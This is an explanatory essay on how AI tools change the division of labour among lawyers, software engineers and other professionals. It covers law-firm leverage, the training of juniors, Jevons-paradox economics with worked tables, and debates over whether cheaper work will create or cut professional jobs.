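# AI and the Division of Labour among Lawyers, Senior Engineers and Other Elite Professionals

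## How experts, junior staff and tools share professional work

Experienced lawyers, software engineers, accountants and consultants seldom do all the work that carries their name. They break a job into pieces, delegate many of them to junior colleagues or tools, check the results and remain responsible for the whole. The elite professions have built their firms, pay and training around this kind of delegation. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write prose and computer code now do a growing share of the work that experts used to give to juniors. Delegating to juniors served more than one purpose, and the effects of this shift depend a good deal on what those purposes were.

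### Partners, associates and leverage

A large commercial law firm belongs to its equity partners, who contribute capital, vote on major decisions and divide the profits. Most of the other lawyers are associates, salaried employees who may one day become partners. Regan (2020), in *Working in a Law Firm*, a guide for law students at Georgetown University, classes associates as junior for their first three years, mid-level for the next three and senior after that. Promotion to partner usually comes after eight to ten years. Many firms also have income partners, who rank between associates and equity partners and receive a salary instead of a share of the profits.

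Lawyers call a single lawsuit or transaction a matter. According to Regan, one partner looks after the relationship with the client and discusses strategy with its general counsel (the company's chief lawyer). A supervising partner divides the matter into parts and assigns them, and junior partners manage the parts. Senior associates gather the facts and draft the briefs and deal documents. Mid-level associates become expert on particular issues and supervise the junior associates, who do research, write memos and produce first drafts. The junior associates supervise paralegals and other staff who are not lawyers. Drafts go back up this chain, and someone more experienced reads them at each level.

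No fixed rule determines exactly who does what. Lexpert, a Canadian legal publisher, found that the mix of partner, associate and paralegal time varied between matters in ways that only the partner's personal preference could explain. It also found that most people in the chain could readily delegate a fifth of their work to the level below.

Partners have a financial reason to pass work down to associates. The firm bills clients more for each associate's hour than the hour costs in salary and overhead, and the partners keep the difference. As an invented example, if an associate's hour costs $200 and is billed at $500, the partners keep $300. A partner with four busy associates therefore earns money from five people's time. The number of junior staff whose work each partner directs and sells is called leverage, which Regan measures as the ratio of lawyers without equity to equity partners.

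### The Cravath system

The arrangement is fairly recent. According to Oller (2020) in the magazine *Financial History*, a typical American law office for most of the nineteenth century held one lawyer, or two partners and a few loosely attached clerks. The clerks worked without pay for some years, did secretarial jobs in exchange for a desk and use of the library, and lived on fees from whatever clients they could find. They learned by reading law books, copying papers and watching the partners. Nobody expected them to contribute much to the firm's legal work.

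Paul Cravath, who became a partner in a Wall Street firm in 1899, thought that letting junior lawyers also work outside the firm divided their loyalties and produced mediocre lawyers. He hired the best law students, paid them to work only for the firm, trained them carefully, worked them very hard, and then either promoted them or let them go. His clients were the new industrial corporations, whose business was too large and complicated for one lawyer and a clerk to handle.

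The firm, now Cravath, Swaine & Moore, still trains associates by rotation. According to Cravath's *Recruiting FAQ*, each associate joins a partner or a small group of partners and moves to another every 15 to 18 months. Partners assign work according to who is free and capable, and associates' pay rises with seniority regardless of hours billed. With few exceptions, the firm's partners began as its associates, according to Cravath's *The Rotation System*. Both sources are recruiting pages, so they are better evidence of how the firm intends the system to work than of what associates experience.

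Galanter and Henderson (2008), in *The Elastic Tournament*, explain why the tournament model made law firms grow. A senior lawyer with more work than one person could handle hired graduates to work on it under supervision. After a long probation the firm promoted the most proficient and dismissed the rest, a rule known as "up or out". Each new partner had more expertise than one person could use, so the firm had to replace the departed associate and also hire more juniors. Firms in many countries copied the scheme after the Second World War. It has loosened since the 1970s, with partners moving between firms and some lawyers staying on permanently as employees. But Galanter and Henderson found that virtually all large American firms still aspired to some version of it.

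### The same division in software

Software companies mostly sell products rather than hours, so leverage in the billing sense matters less to them, but they divide work in a similar way. A senior engineer decides how to split a system into parts and how the parts will communicate. Junior engineers write many of the parts. Tools do much of the rest. Compilers translate code into instructions the machine can run, libraries supply ready-made code for common jobs, and automated tests run the program and flag unexpected results.

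In code review, a colleague reads new code before it joins the shared program. Google requires another engineer to confirm that every change is appropriate and does what its author claims. Reviewers also use their comments to teach. One senior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of how software engineers at both levels work with AI, keeps his comments on others' code short and adds links to documentation or a helpful answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow.

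### What experts delegated and what they kept

Suppose a client wants to buy a brake manufacturer. Framing the problem means working out which risks matter, perhaps lawsuits over faulty parts, and what protection to ask for. Execution means carrying out decisions already made, such as by reading the manufacturer's contracts and drafting the purchase agreement. Verification means checking that the delegated work is correct and taking responsibility for approving it. If the agreement turns out to have a gap, someone must answer for the result to the client and possibly to a court.

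Experts traditionally delegated most of the execution and some of the verification, as when a mid-level associate corrects a junior's memo. They kept most of the framing and could not delegate accountability for the work. The division is less strict in practice. For example, a junior reading contracts may find a clause that changes the whole deal, and a programmer may discover while writing the code that the design cannot work.

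Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *Getting your hands dirty*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, place human judgment at similar points: defining the problem, correcting course during the work, and checking the output before it goes out. They argue that senior lawyers already do these things with teams of associates and can learn to do them with AI. They also warn that excellent practitioners are often poor at directing other people's work, which limits the argument because firms have mostly promoted people for being excellent practitioners.

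### Tacit knowledge and the training bargain

Some of what a professional knows is codified, meaning that it can be written down in a manual, a statute or a database. The rest is tacit, which means that it comes with practice and is hard to write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives an example from investment banking. Filling in a financial model follows a standard procedure, but choosing the right model, or noticing an anomaly that the procedure would miss, takes judgment. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that such skill "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice."

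Researchers use the amount of tacit knowledge a task needs to judge which work AI might take over. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) grades tasks this way, from work that entry-level staff can do by following clear procedures to work that mostly falls to senior people with years of experience. Such an index estimates AI exposure, the share of an occupation's work that current AI could do or speed up.

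Programmers have argued for decades about how much knowledge is irreducibly tacit. In *Programming as theory building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur described programming as building up knowledge that the programmers themselves possess, with the documents as a secondary product. He held that a newcomer cannot master a large program from its code and documentation, and has to work closely with people who already understand it. Donald Knuth, another computer scientist, agreed that programmers build up such knowledge but thought that better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. Jimmy Miller quotes him in an essay defending Naur. If Knuth is right, experts could in principle write down much more of what they know, and a tool could then use it.

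If Naur and Polanyi are right, newcomers need to work beside experts, and routine work has paid for their place there. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, describe a first-year associate who spends weeks reading thousands of documents before a corporate acquisition. The reading also teaches her what normal clauses look like and where to look for risks. Ide cites similar evidence from software, a study of a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

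Economists argue that juniors exchange labour rather than money for this training because a young lawyer cannot use future judgment as collateral for a bank loan, and no contract can specify exactly what a mentor must teach. Under this training bargain, the junior does routine work for low pay or works punishing hours. Cravath's predecessors had a cruder version of the arrangement with their unpaid clerks.

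The years of routine work have also let firms assess junior staff for promotion. Big law firms traditionally watch associates for years before deciding who can win business as well as do the work, according to Semafor's *AI will identify BigLaw’s rainmakers faster* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026), James O'Dowd, who runs the firm Patrick Morgan, says firms across professional services have used junior work to train and assess their future partners.

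Wilkins often points out that nobody has shown that exhausted associates learn efficiently from reading documents at three in the morning. The evidence that juniors learn from being near experts is stronger than the evidence that they learn from doing a lot of routine work, but the two have gone together for so long that it is hard to say which one matters.

### When the delegate is an AI tool

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out programming work over many steps with little human input. An engineer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing files, writes the code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and returns the result for review. Claude Code and Cursor are well-known examples. Legal AI tools work on documents in a similar way, searching case law, reviewing contracts, summarising evidence and drafting. The best known is Harvey, which investors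 value at $11 billion, according to Roberts and Wilkins's *AI & the Legal Profession*. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* describes how the New York firm Paul, Weiss began testing such tools in 2023 and has since built them into everyday drafting and document analysis.

A tool of this kind costs little compared with an associate, is available at any hour, and can work on a hundred documents at once, so execution is no longer the slow part of the job. Roberts and Wilkins observe that in software, the slow and expensive part is now reading what the agents produced and deciding whether it is right. A senior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* complained that AI can generate "tons of code" and that tired reviewers may miss things they should have caught.

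Experts also have to check generative AI differently from older software tools, which follow fixed rules and either give the correct output or fail visibly. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that people without knowledge of the field can't tell generative AI's mistakes from correct answers. The expert also can't step back as they could with a trusted associate, who knows the firm's conventions and corrects routine mistakes unprompted. Roberts and Wilkins find that working with AI agents requires setting direction, correcting and checking, often within a single sitting.

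A tool cannot be liable for anything. Harvard Law Today's *Harvard Law expert explains how AI may transform the legal profession* describes a lawyer whose court filing cited a string of precedents, six of which an AI tool had made up. The lawyer had to answer for the filing. The lawyer would also have been responsible for an associate's research, but an associate has a strong reason to check that a case is real, because they have a licence and a reputation to lose.

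The tool also does not grow into a successor. When a partner corrects an associate's draft, the associate learns from it and may be running matters ten years later. A firm can store its corrections in templates and instructions for the tool, and the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told Axios that firms are racing to get their lawyers' knowledge into AI systems. Naur and Knuth's disagreement applies to how much of that knowledge the systems can capture. The underlying model improves when its developer releases a new one, which competing firms can also buy.

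### Three views of where this leads

Observers who agree on most of these facts expect different futures. A law-firm author takes the hopeful view in Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026), arguing that lower prices will bring in so much work clients could not previously afford that both experts and juniors will be busier than before. A bleaker view is that AI will do so much of the job at every level that clients will need fewer professionals. Ide's work supports a third view, that AI replaces the execution juniors did and makes expert judgment more valuable, so seniors prosper while newcomers lose the work they would have learned from.

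AI's effect on how much work professionals have depends heavily on how far demand grows when work gets cheaper. If AI halves the time and price of a contract review, lawyers will spend 50% more hours on reviews if clients order three times as many, and 45% fewer if clients order only 10% more.

A second disagreement is about who can check AI output. Xu and colleagues assume that people can verify it only within their own expertise, which would keep deep experts in demand. If automated tests or other AI systems can do most of the checking, that demand is less secure.

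It is also unclear whether juniors can still be trained. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible career ladder in which beginners learn by supervising and correcting AI output, but leaves open whether firms will pay to build one. Roberts and Wilkins see promise in simulated negotiations and AI feedback, but note that airlines still require pilots to fly as co-pilots first, even though they train them in simulators.

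People disagree about whether the history of programming is a fair guide to the effects of AI. Compilers and libraries took over work that programmers had once done by hand, and the profession kept growing. But programmers still decided what each part of a program should do and wrote it, and coding agents now do much of that too.

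## The view that cheaper work raises demand for experts

Some expert work is never ordered because it costs too much. A small company may never have its contracts reviewed, and a clinic may run its rota on a spreadsheet because custom software would cost more than it saves. Optimists expect lower prices to bring in enough of these jobs to take up more expert hours than AI saves.

In 2024, when AI models were becoming good at writing working code, the programmer Simon Willison raised the possibility in *Jevons paradox* that cheaper software development would increase demand for programmers. The economist James Bessen, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and some leaders of law firms have since made the argument more fully. Most of them refer to William Stanley Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865).

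### Why better engines burned more coal

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that cheap coal would run out, and hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make it last. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865), thought greater efficiency would use it up faster. When ironmasters need less coal for a ton of iron, their profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of iron falls and buyers want more of it. An industry's coal use is the number of furnaces multiplied by the coal each one burns, so if each burns a third less, the total still rises once the number of furnaces has grown by more than half.

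Jevons's main example was the steam engine, which became at least ten times as efficient in under a century while Britain's coal use kept growing. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, and Jevons remarked that it consumed no coal because its rate of consumption was too high. In the same way, experts are not hired for work that no client can afford.

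He applied the same reasoning to workers. New machinery puts people out of work for a time, he wrote, but demand for the cheaper product eventually creates more employment than before, as the sewing machine had for seamstresses. He did not think the principle held everywhere. If households burned less coal in their fireplaces, he thought, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground.

John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Jevons's point about efficiency has lasted longer than his forecast, and economists now call it the Jevons paradox.

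Jevons claimed that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal than it would have burned with worse ones. Coal use also rises when the population grows or people get richer, but in those cases it would have risen with the old engines too. Some extra use nearly always follows a gain in efficiency, which economists call a rebound effect. It becomes the Jevons paradox only when the extra use is larger than the saving. A profession can therefore adopt AI and keep growing without any paradox if demand for its work was rising anyway.

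### When lower prices create jobs

In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) worked out when the paradox applies to employment. In an industry where L workers each produce A units, output is A × L. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of labour, the price of a unit is the wage divided by A. Higher productivity then reduces the labour needed for each unit, but it also lowers the price, which leads buyers to order more units.

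How much more they order depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it e, and suppose that it stays constant. The price falls as 1/A, so the quantity bought grows as A^e. Dividing by output per worker gives the number of workers:

L is proportional to A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

Employment rises with productivity if e is above 1, falls if e is below 1, and stays the same if e is 1. The table shows what happens when productivity rises by 50%, which cuts the price by a third.

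| Price elasticity of demand | Change in quantity bought | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | none |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

Buyers order more in every row, including the one where employment falls, so evidence that cheaper work attracts new customers does not show whether employment will rise. A 50% productivity gain is also fairly large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies. With a 20% gain, employment would fall by about 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 20% at an elasticity of 2.

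The formula assumes that buyers receive the whole saving. If firms keep part of it, so that a 50% gain in productivity cuts the price by only 18%, employment stays the same even with an elasticity of 2. The formula also assumes that wages stay the same and that the same kind of worker does the work, only faster. Bessen left out cases in which a machine replaces people completely, because he had found them to be rare.

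### Why demand might be elastic enough

Bessen explains high elasticities with an idea from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. People value a product's uses differently and buy it only for those worth more than the price. When the price is too high for most uses, a small cut makes many more of them worth paying for. Once people already buy the product for most of the uses they care about, a further cut adds few.

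For example, suppose the values that companies place on a contract review follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1,000, so that many are low and a few are very high. The elasticity is then the price divided by $1,000. At a price of $3,000 it is 3, so cheaper reviews create jobs for reviewers, but at $500 it is 0.5, and the same improvement in productivity removes jobs. Bessen estimated elasticities of between 2 and 7 for cotton cloth, steel and cars early in each industry's growth, and far below 1 by the late twentieth century, when buyers had most of what they wanted.

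People who take the hopeful view think software is still expensive enough that lower prices will raise demand. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) contrast software with food. People can eat only so many calories, so machines removed most farm jobs, whereas nearly all office work could use more software. Narayanan and Kapoor already see people making small, single-purpose programs that nobody would have paid for before. They accept that consumer apps compete for limited attention, but expect more room for growth in business software, which can take over procedures now done by hand.

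Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, adds that better tools raise demand both by lowering prices and by letting developers improve products and invent new ones. Over several decades, developers gained automated testing, cloud computing and free open-source code, and software output grew faster than output per developer throughout. He finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would have a different effect.

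That record supports Bessen less strongly than it seems to, because software output would also have outgrown productivity if companies had been moving their records and sales online for reasons unrelated to the price of code. Such growth would be weak evidence of what happens when AI cuts the price further. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the Jevons paradox to think about software but treats the size of the demand response as an open empirical question. Bessen says the pattern could end if buyers stop wanting new or better software, or if software no longer needs any human labour.

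### Decide, execute, deliver

Extra demand for software becomes extra demand for engineers only if engineers still do a substantial part of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they will, because software work is a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". These layers largely match framing, execution and verification, though delivering also includes fitting the program into existing systems and maintaining it. Engineers move back and forth between the layers during a project, and they need to understand the program and the business well to decide or deliver. Coding agents reduce the work of executing and leave deciding and delivering largely to people.

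Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, depending on the study. They also cite evidence that agents have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software.

The middle layer matters less than one might expect because it takes up only part of an engineer's time. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them (30%) on execution. If AI reduces that time to zero, the engineer can do the same work in 28 hours. Output per person therefore rises by a factor of at most 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.43, however fast the AI gets. Putting that figure and the two ends of the range for writing code into the employment formula gives the following results.

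| Share of hours spent on execution | Output per person once execution is free | Employment if elasticity is 0.5 | Employment if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.10 times | −5% | +10% |
| 30% | 1.43 times | −16% | +43% |
| 61% | 2.56 times | −38% | +156% |

Thick outer layers of work that AI leaves to people protect engineers from sudden job losses, but they also limit how far the price can fall and so how much new demand can appear. In the middle row, the price drops by 30% once and then stops falling.

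In practice the gain may be smaller still. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If AI eliminates the engineer's 12 hours of execution but adds 4 hours of reviewing, output per person rises by only 25%.

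Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outer layers to last even as AI improves. Deciding what to build depends on users, the market, regulation and the organisation's priorities. When AI can make some of those decisions well, competitors can delegate them too, so a company gains an advantage only from the harder decisions that people still make. The computer scientist Fred Brooks made a similar argument 40 years earlier in "No Silver Bullet", saying that much of the difficulty of software lies in specifying what it should do.

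On delivery, they argue that AI is still too unreliable for a team to release critical code that nobody understands. If it becomes reliable, they think societies can still choose, through law and professional norms, to hold people responsible. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

The crane comparison also suggests a weakness in the argument, since a building site needs far fewer crane operators than it once needed labourers. Even if a person must answer for each result, one engineer could sign for the output of dozens of agents if automated tests did most of the checking. The survey figures may also understate what AI can take over, since they count the time developers spend writing code, and agents now run tests and fix errors as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to law and norms is partly a proposal about what societies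 should require, and companies under pressure to cut costs may resist it.

### When AI can stand in for the expert

Bessen's formula treats AI as something that makes workers faster, but a firm may instead be able to buy AI in place of some workers. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, show how much this changes the result. They imagine a firm that produces reports from software and analysts' hours. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily the firm can swap one for the other. The firm needs both when this number is low, as a surgical team needs both an anaesthetist and monitoring equipment, and can use either when it is high.

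A firm uses 10 units of software and 10 units of analyst time to produce 10 reports. If the software becomes twice as effective, the same analysts can produce 13.3 reports when the elasticity of substitution between software and analyst time is 0.5, and 14.8 when it is 5. The elasticity matters much more if clients still want only 10 reports. The same formula then implies that the firm needs 6.7 units of analyst time at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 1.8 at an elasticity of 5.

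The formula also implies that, if firms sell at cost and wages stay fixed, cheaper technology raises total human hours only when the price elasticity of demand is greater than the elasticity of substitution. A modest response from buyers is enough when the work requires both AI and experts, but even very elastic demand may not be enough when AI can do most of the expert's job.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) illustrates the second case by simulating a labour market in which firms can fill positions with AI. When the price elasticity of demand was 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although Bessen's formula would predict more jobs at that elasticity. The rise was 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case, but firms that could grow gave it new positions, while those that could not used it to replace people.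 The exact numbers depend on the simulation's setup, but it shows that an elasticity just above 1 gives workers little protection once AI can take a whole job.

Whether one task can substitute for another also matters within a single job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who gets better at one task and spends more time on it only if doing more of it can make up for doing less of the others. If the job requires a set amount of every task, the worker finishes the improved one sooner and moves on to the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the second case, since their engineers write code faster and spend the time saved on deciding and delivering.

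The extra work might also go to people who are not engineers. A lawyer who understands what legal software should do may be able to build it with an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen on a large scale. They think the idea confuses "vibe coding", in which a user accepts what the agent produces without checking it, with the work of engineers who supervise agents closely. They note that similar hopes for older programming languages such as COBOL came to nothing. But they concede that it remains to be seen whether today's engineers will fill the new roles. Demand for people who can direct computers could therefore grow even if demand for engineers does not. Pay could also fall. Steele and Cruz cite research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that when technology automates the expert part of an occupation, more people can enter it and wages drop.

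### Legal work that clients could not afford

Gary Wingens, chair of the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, made the hopeful case in Bloomberg Government in June 2026. He argues that clients want their problems solved and have never cared about buying hours, and that hourly rates have made some sophisticated legal work so expensive that it doesn't get done. One client of his firm decided against a large project after seeing the price. The firm later used AI to cut the expected cost by about 70%, even though its hourly rates had gone up, and the client hired it.

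Wingens expects cheaper work to raise demand in litigation too. Before a trial, each side has to search its records and hand over the relevant documents, a process called discovery. In a medium-sized dispute the review alone can cost millions, which makes some good cases not worth bringing. He also thinks AI will make clients busier. Investment funds will look at more deals, technology companies will produce more inventions to protect, and AI itself will cause disputes.

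His project is the best case for the argument, because the firm would have earned nothing from it at the old price. But the same price cut applies to projects that clients would have bought anyway, and the firm has to sell about 3.3 of those to earn the fees it used to earn from one. It has to sell slightly more than that to keep its lawyers as busy, since each project now contains fewer hours at higher rates. The argument therefore depends on how much of a firm's possible work clients would buy only at a lower price, which can't be determined from one project.

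Wingens accepts that companies will use the same AI tools to bring routine legal work back in-house. He expects them to keep the high-volume tasks and send law firms the difficult ones. He has an interest in this outcome, and he discloses that two of his sons practise law and a third is about to start law school.

Ordinary people may have even more unmet need for lawyers than companies do. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that American debt-collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of the people sued lose because they never respond, though many of the claims are weak and responding is not complicated.

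Need turns into demand only when people can pay, and many of these defendants could not afford even a much lower fee. But some of the cost has little to do with legal judgment. In a 2017 survey, lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but billed only 1.9 hours of an eight-hour day, largely because finding clients and administration took up much of the day. AI that handled those tasks could make small firms cheaper to hire without giving any legal advice.

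### Whether legal prices will fall

Kapoor and Narayanan expect cheaper software to create work for engineers, but they and Curl are much less confident that legal help will get cheaper. Most American states forbid people without a law licence from applying the law to someone's particular situation, and it is unclear how those rules apply to AI. LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal forms, has faced lawsuits under these rules for years. In New York, the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people answer debt-collection suits, but an appeals court overturned the order that had protected it from prosecution. Other rules generally stop outside investors from owning law firms, which makes it harder to build large, cheap legal services.

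Another obstacle is that legal work is often adversarial. Winning a lawsuit depends on having a better case than the other side, so if both sides use AI to file more motions and demand more documents, each may pay as much as before for the same result. Curl and colleagues point out that computers made documents far easier to search, yet discovery still accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, though some of that growth may reflect new risks.

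This gives lawyers a different reason to expect plenty of work. Each dispute could involve more legal tasks as they get cheaper, so demand for lawyers could hold up without any new clients. But the people Wingens hopes to bring in would still be unable to afford legal help. There might not be much extra work for lawyers if AI does most of the added tasks, and judges can read only a limited amount.

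Curl and colleagues note that some legal work, such as estate planning, has no opposing side. In such work, faster drafting could lower prices for clients if the rules on who may give legal advice allowed enough competition.

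## The view that fewer professionals will be needed

Demand for software or legal help can grow a great deal without creating jobs for engineers or lawyers. Most people who expect these professions to shrink accept that clients will buy more work as it gets cheaper, but they give four reasons why the extra work may not require more professionals. Productivity may grow faster than sales. Clients may do the new work themselves. Buyers may eventually want little more. And AI may learn to do the deciding and checking that people still do.

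### More software from fewer developers

Stephan Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers and has worked in software for more than 40 years, agrees with the optimists that cheaper code leads to more software, but not that it leads to more developers. He argues in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026) that every new steam engine in Jevons's time needed people to run it, so more engines meant more jobs. He compares a company's software department to the engine and the company's ideas to the fuel, and thinks AI lets a much smaller department turn the same ideas into software.

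Schmidt thinks many companies lack good ideas, not developers, so hiring more developers wouldn't give them more software worth having. He also thinks each developer's output is growing faster than demand, and mentions a freelancer who runs six projects at once. This example shows how far productivity can rise, but not how much clients' orders will grow. A shortage of ideas could also raise demand for developers who have them, and Schmidt advises developers to join customer calls and learn what makes money.

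Some companies could not use much more software even if they had ideas for it. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Jim Rutt, who has spent most of his career building software companies, describes a manufacturer with 50 employees that runs its shop floor on spreadsheets and a whiteboard. Nobody there can specify what a custom program should do, or repair it when it breaks. Rutt calls this the weakest link in his argument that demand will grow. He still thinks growth is more likely, because a company that saves money on code can afford a part-time technical person, and because programs create a need for other programs. For example, a new customer database soon needs reports, backups and compliance logs.

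The number of developers in the United States has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and it reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, according to Bessen. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output grew by about 9.3% a year. Growth of 6% in output per developer and 9.3% in total output would allow employment to grow by about 3% a year. If output per developer grew by 12% a year and sales did not speed up, employment would shrink by about 2.4% a year. Bessen's productivity figures stop in 2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since then.

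Official forecasts do not settle the question either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) that the number of software developers will grow by 15.8% between 2024 and 2034. But its forecasting method assumes that technology advances at its historical pace. The Bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, and Schmidt expects it to be.

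### Work that clients do for themselves

Schmidt thinks the largest new wave of software will come from people who never employed developers, such as a restaurant owner with an unusual supply chain or a teacher who wants a particular kind of gradebook. He has built a newsletter tool and a program for managing his coaching clients, each with one user, because building them had become easier than subscribing to products that didn't quite fit. Developers could therefore lose existing work as well as new work, since the companies that lose those subscriptions employ developers.

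However, Schmidt's own tools are weak evidence about restaurant owners, because he is a very experienced programmer. The argument is also stronger for private tools than for shared systems. A faulty gradebook inconveniences one teacher, but a faulty payroll program can leave hundreds of people unpaid, so a company will want someone who understands it. Schmidt expects companies to keep a small core of specialists for this reason. Those specialists may have many programs to maintain if staff in every department build their own.

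Companies can also use AI to do more of their own legal work, as Wingens accepts. In accounting, most new jobs have already gone to people who are not accountants or auditors. American accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms have added 88,100 jobs (8.8%) since 2021, according to CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted*. Accountants and auditors took only 3,930 of them, and their share of the firms' staff fell from about 32.6% to 30.3%.

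Part of the reason may be that firms could not find accountants. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that fewer people were taking the US licensing exam than at any time since 2006. The figures therefore show that an industry can grow while its central profession hardly does, but not that firms had stopped wanting accountants.

Automation opened inventory clerks' jobs to less expert workers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, found that the number of clerks rose by 175% after computers took over much of their work, while their wages fell by 13%. If AI did the same to contract drafting, there could be more people drafting contracts and fewer who needed a lawyer's training to do it.

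### When buyers have enough

Cotton cloth became much cheaper to make after American mills introduced the power loom in 1814. An article for the World Economic Forum (2016) cites Bessen's finding that machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of weaving jobs rose. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, but people used a hundred times as much cloth, which implies about three times as many workers.

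The growth lasted for more than a century, until people had enough cloth. Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, when a 10% price cut would have led people to buy about 0.2% more. American producers of woven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the fall in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

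The same rise and fall can happen in professional work. Suppose again that companies value a contract review at $1,000 on average, with many low values and a few very high ones. The table shows what happens as AI cuts the price, if wages stay the same and clients receive the whole saving.

| Price of a review | Share of possible reviews that companies buy | Reviewers needed (100 at the starting price) |
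|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 5% | 100 |
| $1,000 | 37% | 246 |
| $500 | 61% | 203 |
| $250 | 78% | 130 |
| $100 | 90% | 61 |

Companies buy 18 times as many reviews at $100 as at $3,000, but need 39% fewer reviewers. If the price took a century to fall that far, as it did with cloth, several generations of reviewers would benefit from the growth. If it took five years, most of the people who trained during the boom would still be early in their careers when the jobs disappeared.

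Bessen expects the elasticity of demand to change slowly over the next ten or twenty years, and thinks faster progress creates jobs faster while demand is still elastic. But he warns that if AI quickly makes financial, health and other services much cheaper, demand for them could be saturated and those industries could lose jobs, as textiles did.

It is hard to tell how close law is to that point. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew while law firms were buying software to search documents for lawsuits, which suggests there was still unmet demand. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to create more firms and more jobs. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, points out that Slok's forecast depends on a lot of unmet demand for memos and financial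 models, and that clients may already be getting most of what they want.

### Bank tellers and bookkeepers

Economists often use bank tellers to show that automation does not have to destroy jobs. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Fortune (2026) describes the number as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, so most of the increase probably came before cash machines were common.

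Later figures show a steep fall in the number of tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 502,700 tellers in 2016. By 2025 there were 339,200, according to government figures in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, which also cites a 19% fall in the number of bank branches between 2014 and 2024. The government expects the number of tellers to fall by another 13% by 2035.

Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that mobile banking caused the decline in teller jobs. Cash machines took over some of tellers' tasks but left branches in place. Phones let customers bank without visiting a branch, so tellers' other tasks went too. The investment firm Marcellus quotes his example of Bank of America, which cut its workforce from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, although those figures cover all staff.

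Tellers are therefore not a clear case of saturated demand, because people still wanted banking but stopped needing tellers for it. Something similar could happen to engineers. A shop that lets an AI agent reorder its stock may never commission a stock-control program, however cheap the program becomes.

Bookkeepers lost work because of the spreadsheet. Before VisiCalc went on sale in 1979, accounting clerks recalculated ledgers by hand whenever a figure changed. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the US fell by a third, while their real hourly pay rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan. Computers had taken over the simpler tasks, and fewer people were qualified to do the rest.

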